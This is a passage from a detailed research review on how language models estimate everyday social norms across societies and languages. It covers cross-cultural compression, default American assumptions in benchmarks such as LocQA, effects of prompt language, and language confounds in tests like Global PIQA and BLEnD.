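The correlations behind these averages varied widely by behaviour. GPT-5's cross-cultural correlation was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The behaviours that were easy or hard for one model were largely the same for the other three.

The survey offers a possible explanation. Eriksson and colleagues had asked participants what someone who disapproved of a behaviour would see as its main problem. The choices included that it was vulgar (coarse or indecent), that it was inconsiderate to others, and that it lacked sense. For the test of models, the team used the share of "vulgar" among these three answers as a scenario's vulgarity marker. This marker had a correlation of 0.48 to 0.54 with the models' accuracy, even when the team held constant how much societies differed in the survey.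 They included this control because larger differences between societies over vulgar behaviour could alone explain why models did better on it, by giving them more variation to detect.

This result depends heavily on kissing, flirting and cursing. Across all 15 behaviours, GPT-5's accuracy follows the marker closely. Without those three, the correlation is only about 0.3, which could easily be chance with only 12 behaviours. The pattern survived when the team removed any single behaviour, but that check would miss a pattern that depends on three together. It is safer to conclude that the models know something about where people accept public affection and swearing than that they understand vulgarity in general.

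Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write about such differences more explicitly. A guidebook will warn visitors about kissing in public but won't mention newspapers. The models may also be inferring the norm from a society's values, which correlate with how it judges vulgar behaviour. A model that knew only how conservative a society was could make a good guess about how it judges kissing in public, but not about how it judges talking in a library. The study can't separate these explanations, because both predict good results for the same behaviours.

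### Why richer societies seem easier

The models' errors were smaller for more developed societies. The team measured error by removing any general tendency to rate a society's scenarios too high or too low, then averaging the size of the remaining errors. Across 85 societies, these errors correlated at −0.52 to −0.77 with the Human Development Index, the United Nations' combined measure of income, education and life expectancy. A model could produce this result without knowing anything about particular countries, so the correlation does not by itself show that models have learned more about rich ones.

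Suppose a model rates laughing at a party +2 and laughing at a funeral −2 in every town. If the real averages are +1.8 and −1.8 in Northtown and +1 and −1 in Southtown, each rating is off by 0.2 in Northtown and by a full point in Southtown. The model's estimates are better for Northtown only because people there, like the model, distinguish more sharply between situations.

Real models behave somewhat like this. Within a society, they spread their ratings across scenarios 1.3 to 1.6 times as widely as the survey did, and ratings in more developed societies tend to have a wider spread. Developed societies' norms also tend to be closer to the average of all the other societies, so a model with only a general picture of human manners will fit them better. When the team adjusted for closeness to the average and for the spread of ratings, most of the link with development disappeared. A small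 advantage for developed societies remained in GPT-5 and Gemini, while in the other two models the remaining advantage was not distinguishable from zero.

The adjustment can't conclusively separate development from the spread of ratings, because the two have a correlation of 0.71 across these societies and too few societies are high on one and low on the other. It also doesn't help people who live in societies with unusual norms, because their assistant's estimates are still less accurate, whatever the reason.

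Another exploratory analysis makes it less likely that the models simply know the West best. The team measured how much of each society's departure from the worldwide average rating showed up in the models' estimates. Where a society was one point more accepting than average, the estimates were typically only 0.2 to 0.4 points more accepting. In all four models, this share was highest for Asia rather than the West, although the margins of error overlap.

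### Asking in the survey's own language

All the results so far come from English prompts, while the survey's participants answered in local languages. A model might know more about Turkish manners when asked in Turkish, so the team repeated the test for 16 societies and 30 scenarios, using the survey's translations of the scenarios and machine translations of the surrounding instructions.

| Model | Compression, English | Compression, local | Correlation, English | Correlation, local |
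|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.235 | 0.330 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.145 | 0.268 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.242 | 0.285 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.304 | 0.427 |

Using local languages reduced the average error within a society by 0.02 to 0.11 points, though the uncertainty interval for that drop reached zero in every model. In GPT-5 and Gemini, compression and correlation both rose by about 0.1. In GPT-5.4 and Claude, compression improved far more than correlation, and Claude's spread doubled while its correlation barely changed. This could happen if a model used the rating scale differently in different languages. If it gave higher numbers in Polish than in Japanese whatever the question, its estimates for Poland and Japan would move apart even if it had no better information about either country.

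To check for this, the team asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four languages. When the language stays the same, any habit tied to it affects all four societies alike and can't add to the differences between them. For GPT-5.4, compression was 0.36 in English and 0.75 when the questions about each society were in its own language. But when all four societies shared a language, the average across the four languages was no higher than in English, so the extra spread came entirely from switching languages between societies. Claude rose from 0.41 to 0.80, and a bit over half of that gain remained with a shared language. Gemini rose from 0.43 to 0.65 and kept less than half of its gain, while GPT-5 didn't gain at all.

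The extra spread could still have been accurate, since a model may recall German customs best in German. So the team also measured how much of a real one-point difference between societies appeared in the estimates. Switching from English to each society's own language raised this figure by 0.16 for GPT-5.4 and 0.05 for Gemini, left it unchanged for Claude and lowered it by 0.07 for GPT-5. No change was larger than about one standard error. With only four societies, the test could have missed a modest improvement, but it gives no good reason to think the wider spread reflects better knowledge.

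Algeria and Saudi Arabia make an even cleaner comparison. Participants in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire, so any difference between the two sets of estimates must come from the country's name. If a model had fully reproduced the surveyed differences, a line fitted through its estimates would have a slope of 1. The slopes ran from −0.02 to 0.10 in English and from −0.19 to 0.06 in Arabic, so none of the models captured how the two countries differ. The comparison excludes kissing, which the models estimate best, because the Saudi questionnaire omitted it.

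These results differ from those of Shen and colleagues, who found that models mostly did worse in local languages. Newer models handle more languages, and the survey's human translations may have been better than the machine-translated questions used in 2024. The tasks also differ, so the two studies can't show how much of the change is due to the models.

### When the prompt names no society

The team also asked the models to rate all 150 scenarios without saying whose ratings to give, then compared each model's answers with its own estimates for the 90 named societies. For GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini, the closest match was the United States. For Claude it was Australia, with the United States a very close second. Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom were also among the closest matches.

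Each model's answers without a named society were only 0.11 to 0.20 points from its estimates for the closest society, but small distances are to be expected when models make all societies look alike. A better comparison is with the average of a model's estimates for the 90 named societies. That average was 0.19 to 0.30 points from the answers without a name, and in each model it was further from them than the United States was. The match with the United States did not arise because the models portray it as a typical society, since in their estimates it ranked between 40th and 81st out of 90 for closeness to the average of the others.

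When the team compared the same answers with what people in each society had said in the survey, the United States was a weaker match, ranking between 4th and 24th out of 90 depending on the model. The models' default answers are therefore closer to how the models portray American norms than to the norms the survey measured. Americans who ask for advice without saying where they live may also get answers that don't quite fit their own society.

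### Better than most Americans at American norms

A separate line of work seems to contradict all this. Eriksson and colleagues cite a 2026 American study by Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, which found that models estimate everyday norms in the United States more accurately than most human participants do. The same four researchers had described a similar comparison a year earlier in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025). In that study, 555 Americans each rated 50 of 555 scenarios on a scale from 0 to 9, and the models estimated the average rating for every scenario.

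GPT-4.5's estimates differed from the average answer by a mean of 0.68 points, a smaller error than that of any of the 555 participants. Participants could answer only in whole numbers. When the team rounded the models' estimates to match, GPT-4.5 still beat 99.6 percent of participants, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 beat between 96 and 99 percent.

However, the models had to predict the average rating, while the people gave their own opinions. Someone who likes singing on buses, but knows that others don't, would look badly informed in this comparison. Strimling and colleagues reasonably argue that a person's rating of appropriateness is largely an estimate of the shared standard, but they agree that a fairer test would ask people to predict the average too.

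Even without that advantage, the models would probably have done well, because a single-country study tests whether they can tell scenarios apart but not whether they can tell societies apart. In the 90-society study, the same answers from the four models gave correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 within a society and 0.23 to 0.33 across societies.

In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, Wang (2026) had two small open models answer 42 questions from the European Social Survey as people from 30 countries. With all questions and countries pooled, the correlation between one model's country averages and the real ones was 0.82. When the correlation was calculated separately for each question, the median was 0.44. Much of the pooled figure only reflected that some questions get higher numbers than others everywhere, so an analyst who relied on it could easily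 overestimate how well the model knows the differences between countries.

Outside the United States, the models' advantage over individual people also shrinks. In the 90-society study, they beat 46 to 82 percent of a society's respondents on average. Each model beat 92 percent or more in at least one society, and 17 percent or fewer in at least one other. Claude did best by this measure although its cross-cultural correlation was the lowest of the four, so beating most locals doesn't prove that a model can tell one society from another. Neither study asked people to estimate the norms of societies other than their own, so neither shows how well people can tell societies apart.

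Models also misjudge some American norms. GPT-4.5 rated the acceptability of reading in church at 2.73 out of 9, while Americans' average rating was 6.43. Strimling and colleagues suspect that the model interpreted "reading" as being absorbed in a book, while the participants thought of hymns and scripture. All four models rated kissing at the cinema as more acceptable than Americans did, perhaps because films and novels often show it. Errors like these may partly explain why the models' picture of the United States differs from the survey results.

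### Missing knowledge, poor prompts or poor use of numbers

Compression could have several causes. A model may not have learned how societies differ. It may have learned this but not use it in response to a given prompt (a failure of elicitation). Or it may have learned which societies are stricter but give numbers that are too close together (a failure of calibration). Eriksson and colleagues say their analyses can't distinguish between these causes, but the figures put limits on the calibration explanation.

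If calibration were the only problem, stretching the estimates would fix it, as it largely would for Model A. Let σ be the survey's standard deviation across societies, C the compression and r the correlation. Leaving aside errors in the overall level, the average squared error is

σ²(1 + C² − 2rC).

A model that gave every society the same rating would have C = 0 and an error of σ². For any given r, the error is smallest when C equals r. Model A has an r of 0.87, so spreading its estimates more than twice as widely would halve its error. The real models had an r of about 0.3, so their best value of C is also about 0.3. Stretching their estimates to the survey's full spread (C = 1) would raise the error to about 1.4σ², which is worse than giving every society the same rating.

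An estimator with weak information should understate differences, just as a forecaster who knows little about tomorrow should stay close to the seasonal average. On a typical scenario, the models' estimates, with compression of 0.43 to 0.49, already vary more than their correlations justify. Calibrating the models to show larger differences might help with kissing, where they capture the pattern well, but for most scenarios it would only make their errors larger.

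The models don't generally bunch numbers together either, since they exaggerated the differences between scenarios within societies. Compression also appears with other subjects. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) reports that four models understated differences in life satisfaction between countries, even though each prompt included the person's country and facts such as income and health. In Wang's study, the spread between countries was only 22% to 28% of the real spread.

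Faulty elicitation is harder to rule out, and Wang found a clear case. One model ranked countries in roughly reverse order on 11 of the 42 questions, including whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. On 10 of the 11, a low number meant agreement, but most prompts gave only a range such as 1 to 5. When Wang labeled both ends of the scale, most of the reversals disappeared. The model had roughly the right associations but had misread the scale. Eriksson and colleagues described both ends of their scale, so this fault can't explain their results, but other elicitation faults might.

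Other ways of asking can also reveal more of what models know. In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the spread of human answers or the share of people choosing each option. These estimates matched real disagreement better than the spread of a model's replies when it was asked the same question many times. The result concerns disagreement within a population, so it doesn't show that this method would distinguish Algerian norms from Saudi ones. The study also found that models judge their own errors poorly, which makes it risky to ask a model which countries it is unsure about.

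*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) addresses a similar shortfall. When a prompt names a country, the model's answers move towards that country's measured values but don't reach them. The paper proposes building simulated respondents from the values that real people reported in surveys. This may well give better estimates, but some of the improvement would come from the survey data rather than from what the model had already learned.

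The evidence tends to suggest that models don't know which everyday norms hold where, at least for ordinary behaviours. Rewording the question, changing the scale and switching languages all left only a weak match between models' ratings and people's. Asking GPT-5 specifically about university students gave a correlation of 0.30 with students' own ratings, compared with 0.28 for the general prompt. But all these prompts asked for a numerical rating for one society at a time.

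A better test of elicitation would ask models which of two societies accepts a behaviour more, instead of asking for numerical ratings. If ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.3 means that the models' ratings order about 60 percent of pairs correctly. If a model got 80 percent right when asked directly, it would have knowledge that the rating task failed to bring out. If it stayed near 60 percent, it would more likely lack the knowledge.

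## Whose norms does a model assume when no country is named?

A prompt that names a country tells the model which place to answer for, so it can't show which place the model would otherwise assume. For example, GPT-4o says pumpkins are green when asked about pumpkins in Japan, but orange when asked in Japanese without mention of Japan. An auditor who asked only the first question would mark the answer correct and wouldn't find out that the model's default is orange. People have defaults like this too. Veselovsky and colleagues cite a study of Japanese speakers learning English, who often say pumpkins are green when asked in English, but orange when asked about pumpkins in America.

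To find a default, an auditor has to leave the country out and use questions whose answers point back to particular places.

### How much difference naming the country makes

Veselovsky and colleagues built a test of this kind in English, Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali. Each question has two options, one American and one from a country that speaks another of these languages. For example, one question asks for the most common alcoholic drink "around here" and offers rakı and whiskey. The team asked it in English after the sentence "I live in Turkey", and also in Turkish without mentioning a country, so that only the language hinted at the place. They call the difference the explicit–implicit localization gap:

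gap = P(local answer | English question, country named) − P(local answer | translated question, no country named).

The gap was usually above 10 percentage points across seven models, and larger models had smaller gaps. It was 37 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 20 for the 70B version, and 35 points for Google's Gemma 2 9B and 22 for the 27B version. The largest gap was 68 points, for Aya-8B in Bengali. That model must have picked the local option less than a third of the time when the prompt named no country. Guessing would have given 50 percent, so it favored the American options.

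The gap also depends heavily on what the questions are about. These are the shares of local answers for Gemma 2 9B, which the team studied most closely:

| Questions | No country named | Country named | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's likely city | 43% | 100% | 57 points |
| The user's likely name | 61% | 91% | 30 points |
| Food, drink, traditions and laws (written by OpenAI's o1-preview) | 56% | 79% | 23 points |
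| CulturalBench, an existing set of questions about cultures | 75% | 86% | 11 points |

Questions about cities and names make up 60 percent of the test. They show whether a model infers a user's location from the language, but they are not about customs, and they become very easy once the prompt says where the user lives. Naming the country made the least difference on CulturalBench, the part of the test closest to everyday norms.

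Gemma 2 9B's default was also weak. When no country was named, it picked the local option 55 to 62 percent of the time for Turkey, Russia, France and Bangladesh, and the American option only 60 percent of the time for the United States. These rates are closer to no default than to an American one. The gap compares prompts that differ both in language and in whether they name a country, so a model that reads Bengali badly could show a gap without assuming any country.

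A small hint was often enough to make up for the missing country name. When the team added one local word before the question, such as the name of a dish or a currency, the gap shrank sharply in every model and language. Real conversations often contain such words, so tests without them probably overstate how often users get an answer for the wrong place.

However, naming the country may make answers less varied and more stereotypical. The team gave models 24 open-ended requests, such as a bedtime story or an explanation of photosynthesis, and collected 30 answers to each, with and without the user's country. They used another model to score how similar the answers to each request were. With the country named, average similarity rose from 0.337 to 0.368 in Gemma 2 9B and from 0.301 to 0.332 in Llama 3.1 8B. In GPT-4o it rose from 0.317 to 0.324, which is about the size of the measurement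 error. GPT-4o, used as a judge, also rated the answers with a named country as more stereotypical. The evidence for these drawbacks is modest, because the loss of variety is small and nobody from the countries concerned rated the stereotypes.

### Changing the default from inside the model

Veselovsky and colleagues also tried to change Gemma 2 9B's default without naming a country. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, which it updates in a series of layers. The team recorded these numbers (h) for questions that began "I live in Turkey" and for the same questions without that sentence, and took the difference between the averages:

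v = mean(h with the country named) − mean(h without it).

Steering adds a multiple of v to the model's activations at one layer while it answers a question. When the question named no country, steering raised the share of local answers from 56 to 70 percent for Turkey and from 55 to 74 percent for Russia, but by only 7 points for France. Naming the country had given 91 percent for Turkey and 86 percent for Russia.

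The adjustment also worked on questions that weren't used to calculate it. When the team calculated v only from questions about names, v raised the share of correct answers about cities from 43 to 67 percent. An average of other countries' adjustments, excluding Turkey's, raised the share of correct answers for Turkey to 68 percent. One option was always American, so that average might only have pushed the model away from American answers. However, the team saw a similar improvement when every option came from a different country.

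In all five languages, steered answers to the open-ended requests were more varied than answers to prompts that named a country, and GPT-4o rated them less stereotypical. On CulturalBench, though, steering raised the share of local answers by only about 3 percentage points. The experiment is good evidence that models have local knowledge they don't use by default, but mostly for names, cities and simple facts.

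### LocQA: open questions in 12 languages

In April 2026, Mor-Lan and colleagues released LocQA, a test with open-ended questions. Unlike a test with two options, it can show what a model would say without being given answers to choose from. Its 44 questions cover facts that vary from place to place, such as the legal drinking age, the national emergency number, the start of the fiscal year and the usual date format. Annotators translated the questions into 12 languages and gave the correct answers for 49 locales, making 2,156 question-answer pairs. A locale is a country paired with one of its languages, so Canada appears under both English and French.

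The translators had to leave the country unspecified. In Hebrew, for example, they used the general word for a parliament, because "Knesset" would have implied Israel. The team then gave 32 models each question with no instructions, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash identify which answers each response offered as correct. People who checked 80 of its judgements agreed with 92 percent of them.

To measure US bias, the team compared how often a model offers the American answer with how often that answer is correct locally anyway:

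B_US = (1/|Q|) Σ_q [A_US ∈ M(q, L)] − (1/(|Q| × |C_L|)) Σ_q Σ_c [A_US = A(q, c)].

Here Q is the set of questions, M(q, L) is the set of answers the model offers to question q in language L, C_L is the set of locales c that use the language, A(q, c) is the correct answer in locale c, and A_US is the American answer. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The subtraction corrects for local answers that match the American one. The drinking age in Indonesia is 21, as in the United States, so a model that answers "21" in Indonesian may be right. If one of a language's four locales shares the American answer to a question, the expected share for that question is 0.25.

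The team calculated the score for each of the 11 languages other than English and averaged the results. Across all models, 50 percent of responses included the American answer, compared with an expected 26 percent, so the average bias was 0.50 − 0.26 = 0.24. Scores for individual models ranged from about 0 for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4.

These responses differ greatly in how much harm they would do:

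- In 6.5 percent of responses, the American answer replaced the local one. Asked in French when the constitution was signed, one model gave the date of the American constitution.
- In 17.5 percent, the model gave a correct local answer and added the American one. Asked in Korean for the international phone code, one listed the codes for Korea, the United States and Canada, and Japan.
- In 8.7 percent, it chose an answer that is valid in the United States and in some of the language's locales but not others. One example is "911" in Spanish, which works in Mexico but not in Spain.

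The Korean reply would have suited a user in Seoul, but it counts as much towards B_US as the French one. The Spanish reply could reflect a preference for Mexico as easily as one for the United States. Only the French reply clearly shows a model assuming that the user is American. About one in eight of the replies that contain the American answer are of this kind.

A model that lists several countries also tends to score high. If it answered every question with a full table of countries, including the United States, its observed share would be 100 percent and its bias 0.74, far above Grok 4's, although every user would find the right answer in the table. A model that avoids concrete answers gets a low score. About 18 percent of responses contained no answer from the key, ranging from 5 to 51 percent across models. When the team excluded these responses, the ranking of models stayed similar.

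LocQA also does not measure how often models add answers from foreign countries other than the United States. Without a comparable figure for a country such as China or the United Kingdom, it is hard to tell how much of the excess is specifically American and how much comes from a general tendency to add foreign examples.

### Countries that share a language

A Spanish question could come from any of 20 LocQA locales. To see which of them models favor, Mor-Lan and colleagues divided each country's share of the answers that models gave by its share of the answers in the key:

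B_R(c) = P_obs(c) / P_exp(c).

A value above 1 means a country's answers appear more often than expected. Suppose Northtown and Southtown share a language but have different answers to all 40 questions on a test. If a model gives Northtown's answer 30 times and Southtown's 10 times, the observed shares are 0.75 and 0.25, while the expected share is 0.5 for each. Northtown scores 1.5 and Southtown 0.5. The team summarised a model's regional bias as the average distance from 1, which here is 0.5.

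Spanish answers favored Spain, Mexico, Argentina and the United States over Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. French answers over-represented France and under-represented Haiti, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Mali. English answers favored the United States over South Africa, New Zealand and Australia.

Countries with more speakers of a language tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.64. The relationship was closer to logarithmic than proportional, with ten times as many speakers associated with a score only 0.19 higher. This curve explained 41 percent of the variation between countries. Much of the rest might come from how much people write online in and about each country, which the study did not measure.

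Regional bias isn't necessarily a fault. The measure weights countries equally, but their populations differ widely. An assistant that gave Uruguay and Mexico equal weight when answering in Spanish would be wrong more often than one that always assumed Mexico. But the one that assumed Mexico would be wrong for Uruguayans whenever the two countries' answers differed.

LocQA covers laws, dates, measures and similar facts, not norms of conduct. Its question about the most common phone greeting comes closest to an everyday norm. Models showed little US bias on the topic labelled "leisure and culture" (0.07, compared with 0.30 for "state and country"), but that topic has only three questions, on football World Cups, family size and the retirement age. Those questions don't test whether a model would assume American customs about dinner guests or flirting. In the 90-society study, the ratings models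 gave when no society was named are more direct evidence about conduct, but only for English prompts.

### Did tuning make the default more American?

Mor-Lan and colleagues also compared about a dozen open base models with versions their developers had trained to follow instructions. Base models often ramble when given only a question, so the team first showed both versions three short example questions with universal answers, such as 2 + 2. In every model family, the tuned version had a higher US bias than the base version, while regional bias tended to fall. The team calls this a "Cultural Alignment Tax" and suggests that current alignment practices sacrifice cultural nuance.

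Tuned models also listed more answers per question, which could produce both changes even if alignment training doesn't teach models to put American norms first. Suppose a base model answers the Korean question about phone codes with "+82", and its tuned version adds the codes for the United States and Japan. The tuned version counts as giving the American answer, although it still gives the Korean one. Regional bias can fall for the same reason. If the model in the Northtown example listed both towns' answers every time, each town would score exactly 1.

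The figures fit this explanation. Across the pairs of models, the rise in the number of answers correlated with the rise in US bias at 0.95. Part of this correlation is automatic, because an added American answer raises both measures. Longer lists correlated more weakly with lower regional bias, at 0.47, and chance alone would produce a correlation that strong about 15 percent of the time.

Mor-Lan and colleagues trace the rise in US bias to longer lists, but they add that tuned models keep choosing the United States as the extra example. That preference is real, and people who ask in Korean may well find it tiresome, but it does much less harm than replacing the Korean answer. Showing that tuned models more often assume the user is American would require counting only the first answer, asking both versions of the model for a single answer, or reporting how often each version leaves out the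 local answer entirely. Even that would not separate the effects of preference training from those of supervised fine-tuning.

In a further experiment, the prompts named the place, as in "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?" Among models that were right more than 70 percent of the time, the more accurate ones made a larger share of their errors by giving the American answer (a correlation of 0.64). They may still have given it less often, because they made fewer errors overall. For example, if a model is right 75 percent of the time and a fifth of its errors are American, it makes 5 American errors per 100 questions. A model that is right 95 percent of the time makes only 2, even if two-fifths of its errors are American. The result suggests that American answers are among the last errors to disappear as models improve.

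### Whose rules do chatbots assume?

LocQA's results suggest that models too often ignore what the user's language implies about the place. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, found the opposite problem in Chinese. They wrote 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage", without naming a country. They gave these in English and Mandarin Chinese to seven models, four from American developers and three from Chinese ones. Each model answered each prompt with no added instructions, with an instruction to be helpful and concise, and with an instruction to give a single answer. A bilingual annotator labelled all 2,520 responses by the country whose institutions they mainly described. A second annotator relabelled 150 of them and agreed with the first on 83 percent.

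Pooled across the seven models, the percentages of responses were:

| Instruction | Language | United States | China | Another country | Several countries | No particular country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | English | 24 | 4 | 1 | 46 | 25 |
| None | Chinese | 1 | 51 | 0 | 12 | 35 |
| Give a single answer | English | 75 | 1 | 16 | 0 | 8 |
| Give a single answer | Chinese | 2 | 53 | 1 | 0 | 43 |

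Without extra instructions, most answers in English compared countries or stayed general, while half of the answers in Chinese described China. In all seven models, Chinese prompts drew more answers about China than English prompts did, and English prompts drew more about the United States. The prompt's language affected the answers far more than the developer's location did. The Chinese developers' models described American institutions 81 percent of the time when they had to give a single answer in English, compared with 70 percent for the American developers' models.

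Some of this may come from clues in the wording, since a single local word can shift a model's answer. The Chinese prompts use simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China and Singapore but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong, and the English prompts use American spellings such as "labor". Wang and Suresh say they measured what users of each language get, not the effect of language alone.

The audit and LocQA conflict less than they seem to. When Wang and Suresh's models answered in Chinese without extra instructions, only 1 percent of responses described the United States alone. The closest figure in LocQA is the 6.5 percent of responses that gave the American answer in place of the local one. Its 50 percent figure counts every response that included the American answer. LocQA also averages over languages such as Hindi, Hebrew and Indonesian, which models may associate less strongly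 with their countries than they associate Chinese with China. The audit tested only one language besides English, so it can't show how widely its pattern holds.

In the audit, English seems less tied to one country than Chinese, as long as the model is free to compare countries. When forced to choose one in English, models default to American norms. Telling models to be direct and concise hardly changed how often they settled on one country, but telling them to give a single answer roughly doubled it. A developer who asks for a single answer to keep a chatbot's replies short could therefore unintentionally make it assume a country.

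The two kinds of error affect different people. If a model ignores the language, a person in Jakarta who asks in Indonesian may get American rules. If it relies on the language too much, a Chinese speaker who has moved to Germany may get Chinese rules. Immigrants are especially vulnerable to the second error because they may not know the local system well enough to notice it.

### Assuming a place, listing several, or asking

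An assistant that doesn't know the place can assume one, give answers for several, or ask. Assuming is quickest, and it works when most users live in the assumed place or when a wrong answer does little harm. Let p be the chance that the assumption is right, L the cost of a wrong answer, and c the bother of answering a question from the assistant. On average, asking is better when

(1 − p) × L > c.

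Suppose 80 percent of the people who ask about dinner live in Northtown. If arriving an hour before the host is ready is 20 times as bad as having to answer one short question, then (1 − 0.8) × 20 = 4, which is greater than 1, so the assistant should ask. For a pub quiz, where a mistake might be only twice as bad as having to answer the question, the result is 0.4, so the assistant should answer without asking. This calculation ignores who gets the wrong answers. If the assistant always assumes Northtown, they all go to people from elsewhere, which is a reason to ask somewhat more often than the calculation suggests.

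Listing the norms of several places avoids a clarifying question and helps everyone whose place is on the list. But someone has to choose the places, and LocQA's results suggest that models tend to include the United States and large countries, so a list of three Spanish-speaking countries is likely to omit Honduras. Long lists are also tedious to read. For everyday norms, a short contrast such as "some hosts expect you at eight sharp, others closer to nine" may be enough to warn a guest to check, even if it doesn't mention Southtown.

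Asking users which country they mean gives the most reliable answer but slows everyone down. Wang and Suresh recommend it for subjects such as tax, healthcare and immigration, where rules vary by country and mistakes have serious consequences. They acknowledge that frequent questions could burden newcomers, the people they most want to protect. If the assistant has to answer first, they suggest that it briefly compare countries or, if it describes only one, name that country at the start. Adding "In the United States" takes only four words and lets a reader in Toronto see that the advice doesn't apply. Naming the country is probably the best minimum for everyday norms too, because a question before every piece of etiquette advice would soon become annoying.

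Declining to answer is less helpful than asking for more information. In Veselovsky and colleagues' test, when the prompt gave no country, GPT-4o declined 64 percent of the questions about the user's likely city and 32 percent of those about names. Declining was sensible for questions that nobody could answer without more information, but someone who wants to know when to arrive for dinner needs a follow-up question or a conditional answer.

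OpenAI gives broadly similar guidance on ambiguous requests in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, which it revised in October 2026. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example in which a user is comparing job offers. The model may rely on priorities that the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it states those assumptions and lets the user correct them. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi interprets the new text to mean that the model should cover the possible meanings of an ambiguous question where it can, and seek clarification as needed. For a question about dinner, this guidance would favor an answer that states which place it assumes and invites a correction.

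Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the revision also asks models to follow relevant social norms and explains how memories of earlier conversations should shape how they understand a user. Memory could save people from having to say where they live every time, but the relevant norms are not always those of the user's home. Someone from Northtown who is invited to dinner in Southtown needs to know when guests arrive in Southtown. An assistant that relied on a stored home address would tell them to arrive an hour too early.

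## How much of a gap between countries is a gap between languages?

Suppose an auditor asks a model about everyday norms in two towns, using each town's own language, and the model scores 80 percent on Northtown and 52 percent on Southtown. The model may have learned much less about Southtown, or language alone could account for the whole gap, because a model that has learned a custom can still be marked wrong for reasons that arise at several points between the question and the score.

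### From training text to score

Language starts to matter in training, because a model learns customs mainly from text. If a community writes little online, the model has little to learn from and really does lack knowledge of its customs. The same shortage of text makes the model worse at reading and writing the community's language, so poor knowledge and poor language skills often occur together.

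Translating the question can lower the score further. *Global PIQA* (2025), a commonsense test that more than 350 researchers built for 141 language varieties, originally included a question that depended on the difference between melting sugar and dissolving it. At least 25 of the varieties use one verb for both, and the team dropped the question.

The model then has to understand what it reads. Falcon-40B's score of zero on Iran in Farsi, for example, came from failing to follow the instructions. The model also has to word its answer as a local person would. When Myung and colleagues examined GPT-4's wrong answers about North Korea, they marked 18 percent as unnatural because they used wording found only in South Korea.

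Finally, the scoring software has to recognise a correct answer. In Persian, bread is *nan* in formal writing and *nun* in everyday speech. Iranmanesh, Davoudi and colleagues (2026) point out in *TARAZ* that exact word matching treats these as different answers.

Small losses at each point add up. Say the model knows 80 percent of the norms in both towns and loses nothing in Northtown's language. In Southtown's language, 95 percent of the questions survive translation, the model understands 85 percent of those, it words 90 percent of its answers as a local would, and the software recognises 90 percent of those. Its score is then

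0.80 × 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 0.52.

That is the 28-point gap the auditor found, although the model knows both towns equally well.

### Global PIQA: new language, new customs, new questions

One part of *Global PIQA* shows how completely language and culture can be mixed. Native speakers of 136 language varieties each wrote or checked 100 items in their own language. About 60 percent of the items involve local foods, customs or other things specific to a culture. Each item has one right and one wrong option, so guessing scores 50 percent.

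The best model scored 59 percent on the items in Burushaski, a language of northern Pakistan. The model may read Burushaski badly or know little about life in the region, or the writers may have produced unusually hard items. All three factors vary with the language, so the score alone isn't enough to separate their effects.

The other part uses the same questions in every language. The team translated 103 questions from English into 131 language varieties, and native speakers corrected the translations. The questions cover matters such as how objects behave, and the writers avoided local customs as far as they could. The best-performing commercial model still scored 68 points lower in its worst language than in its best. The widest gap between countries that Myung and colleagues found for GPT-4 on BLEnD was smaller, at 57 points. Language can therefore produce a gap this large even when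 the questions involve hardly any local customs.

The corrections to the translations support this explanation. A version of Google's Gemini drafted the translations, and native speakers changed an average of 25 characters per question. They had to change far more for three Nigerian languages: 274 characters for Ekpeye, 209 for Idoma and 132 for Urhobo. These three are also among the four languages with the lowest scores on the translated questions. The highest score from any model was 33 percent for Ekpeye, 37 for Idoma and 66 for Urhobo, compared with 25 for guessing among the four options.

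Translated questions are not perfectly equivalent either. Urhobo has its own words for only red, white and black, so the translator borrowed words for blue and yellow. Ekpeye has no terms for north, south, east or west, so the team removed two questions from the Ekpeye version. These problems affect only a handful of questions, too few to explain a gap of 68 points.

Comparing scores on the translated and local questions might seem to separate language from culture. In Lingala, a language of central Africa, the best score was 92 percent on the translated questions and 72 percent on the local ones. In Plateau Malagasy, spoken in Madagascar, the best scores were 95 and 76 percent. *Global PIQA* interprets these gaps as showing that the models' cultural knowledge is weaker than their linguistic ability.

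The drops are larger than they look, because guessing is easier with two options than with four. If a model guesses whenever it doesn't know, the share it knows is

(score − chance) / (1 − chance).

For Lingala, this falls from 89 percent on the translated questions to 44 percent on the local ones.

However, Isoko, another Nigerian language, shows the opposite pattern, with scores of 60 percent on the translated questions and 96 percent on the local ones. The local Isoko questions were probably easy, since models are unlikely to know Isoko customs well but be unable to work out how ordinary objects behave. The local Lingala questions may have been hard. The Lingala result is a reason to look for missing cultural knowledge, but it doesn't establish how much is missing.

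### What happened when BLEnD changed the prompt's language

BLEnD allows a closer comparison because it has the same questions and the same people's answers in both English and a local language. In 2024, Myung and colleagues used it to test 16 models. On average, the models did better in Spanish than in English on questions about Spanish-speaking countries, and better in Chinese than in English on questions about China. They did better in English on questions about Azerbaijan, West Java and Ethiopia. Myung and colleagues concluded that models show more cultural knowledge in the local language if they are good enough at that language.

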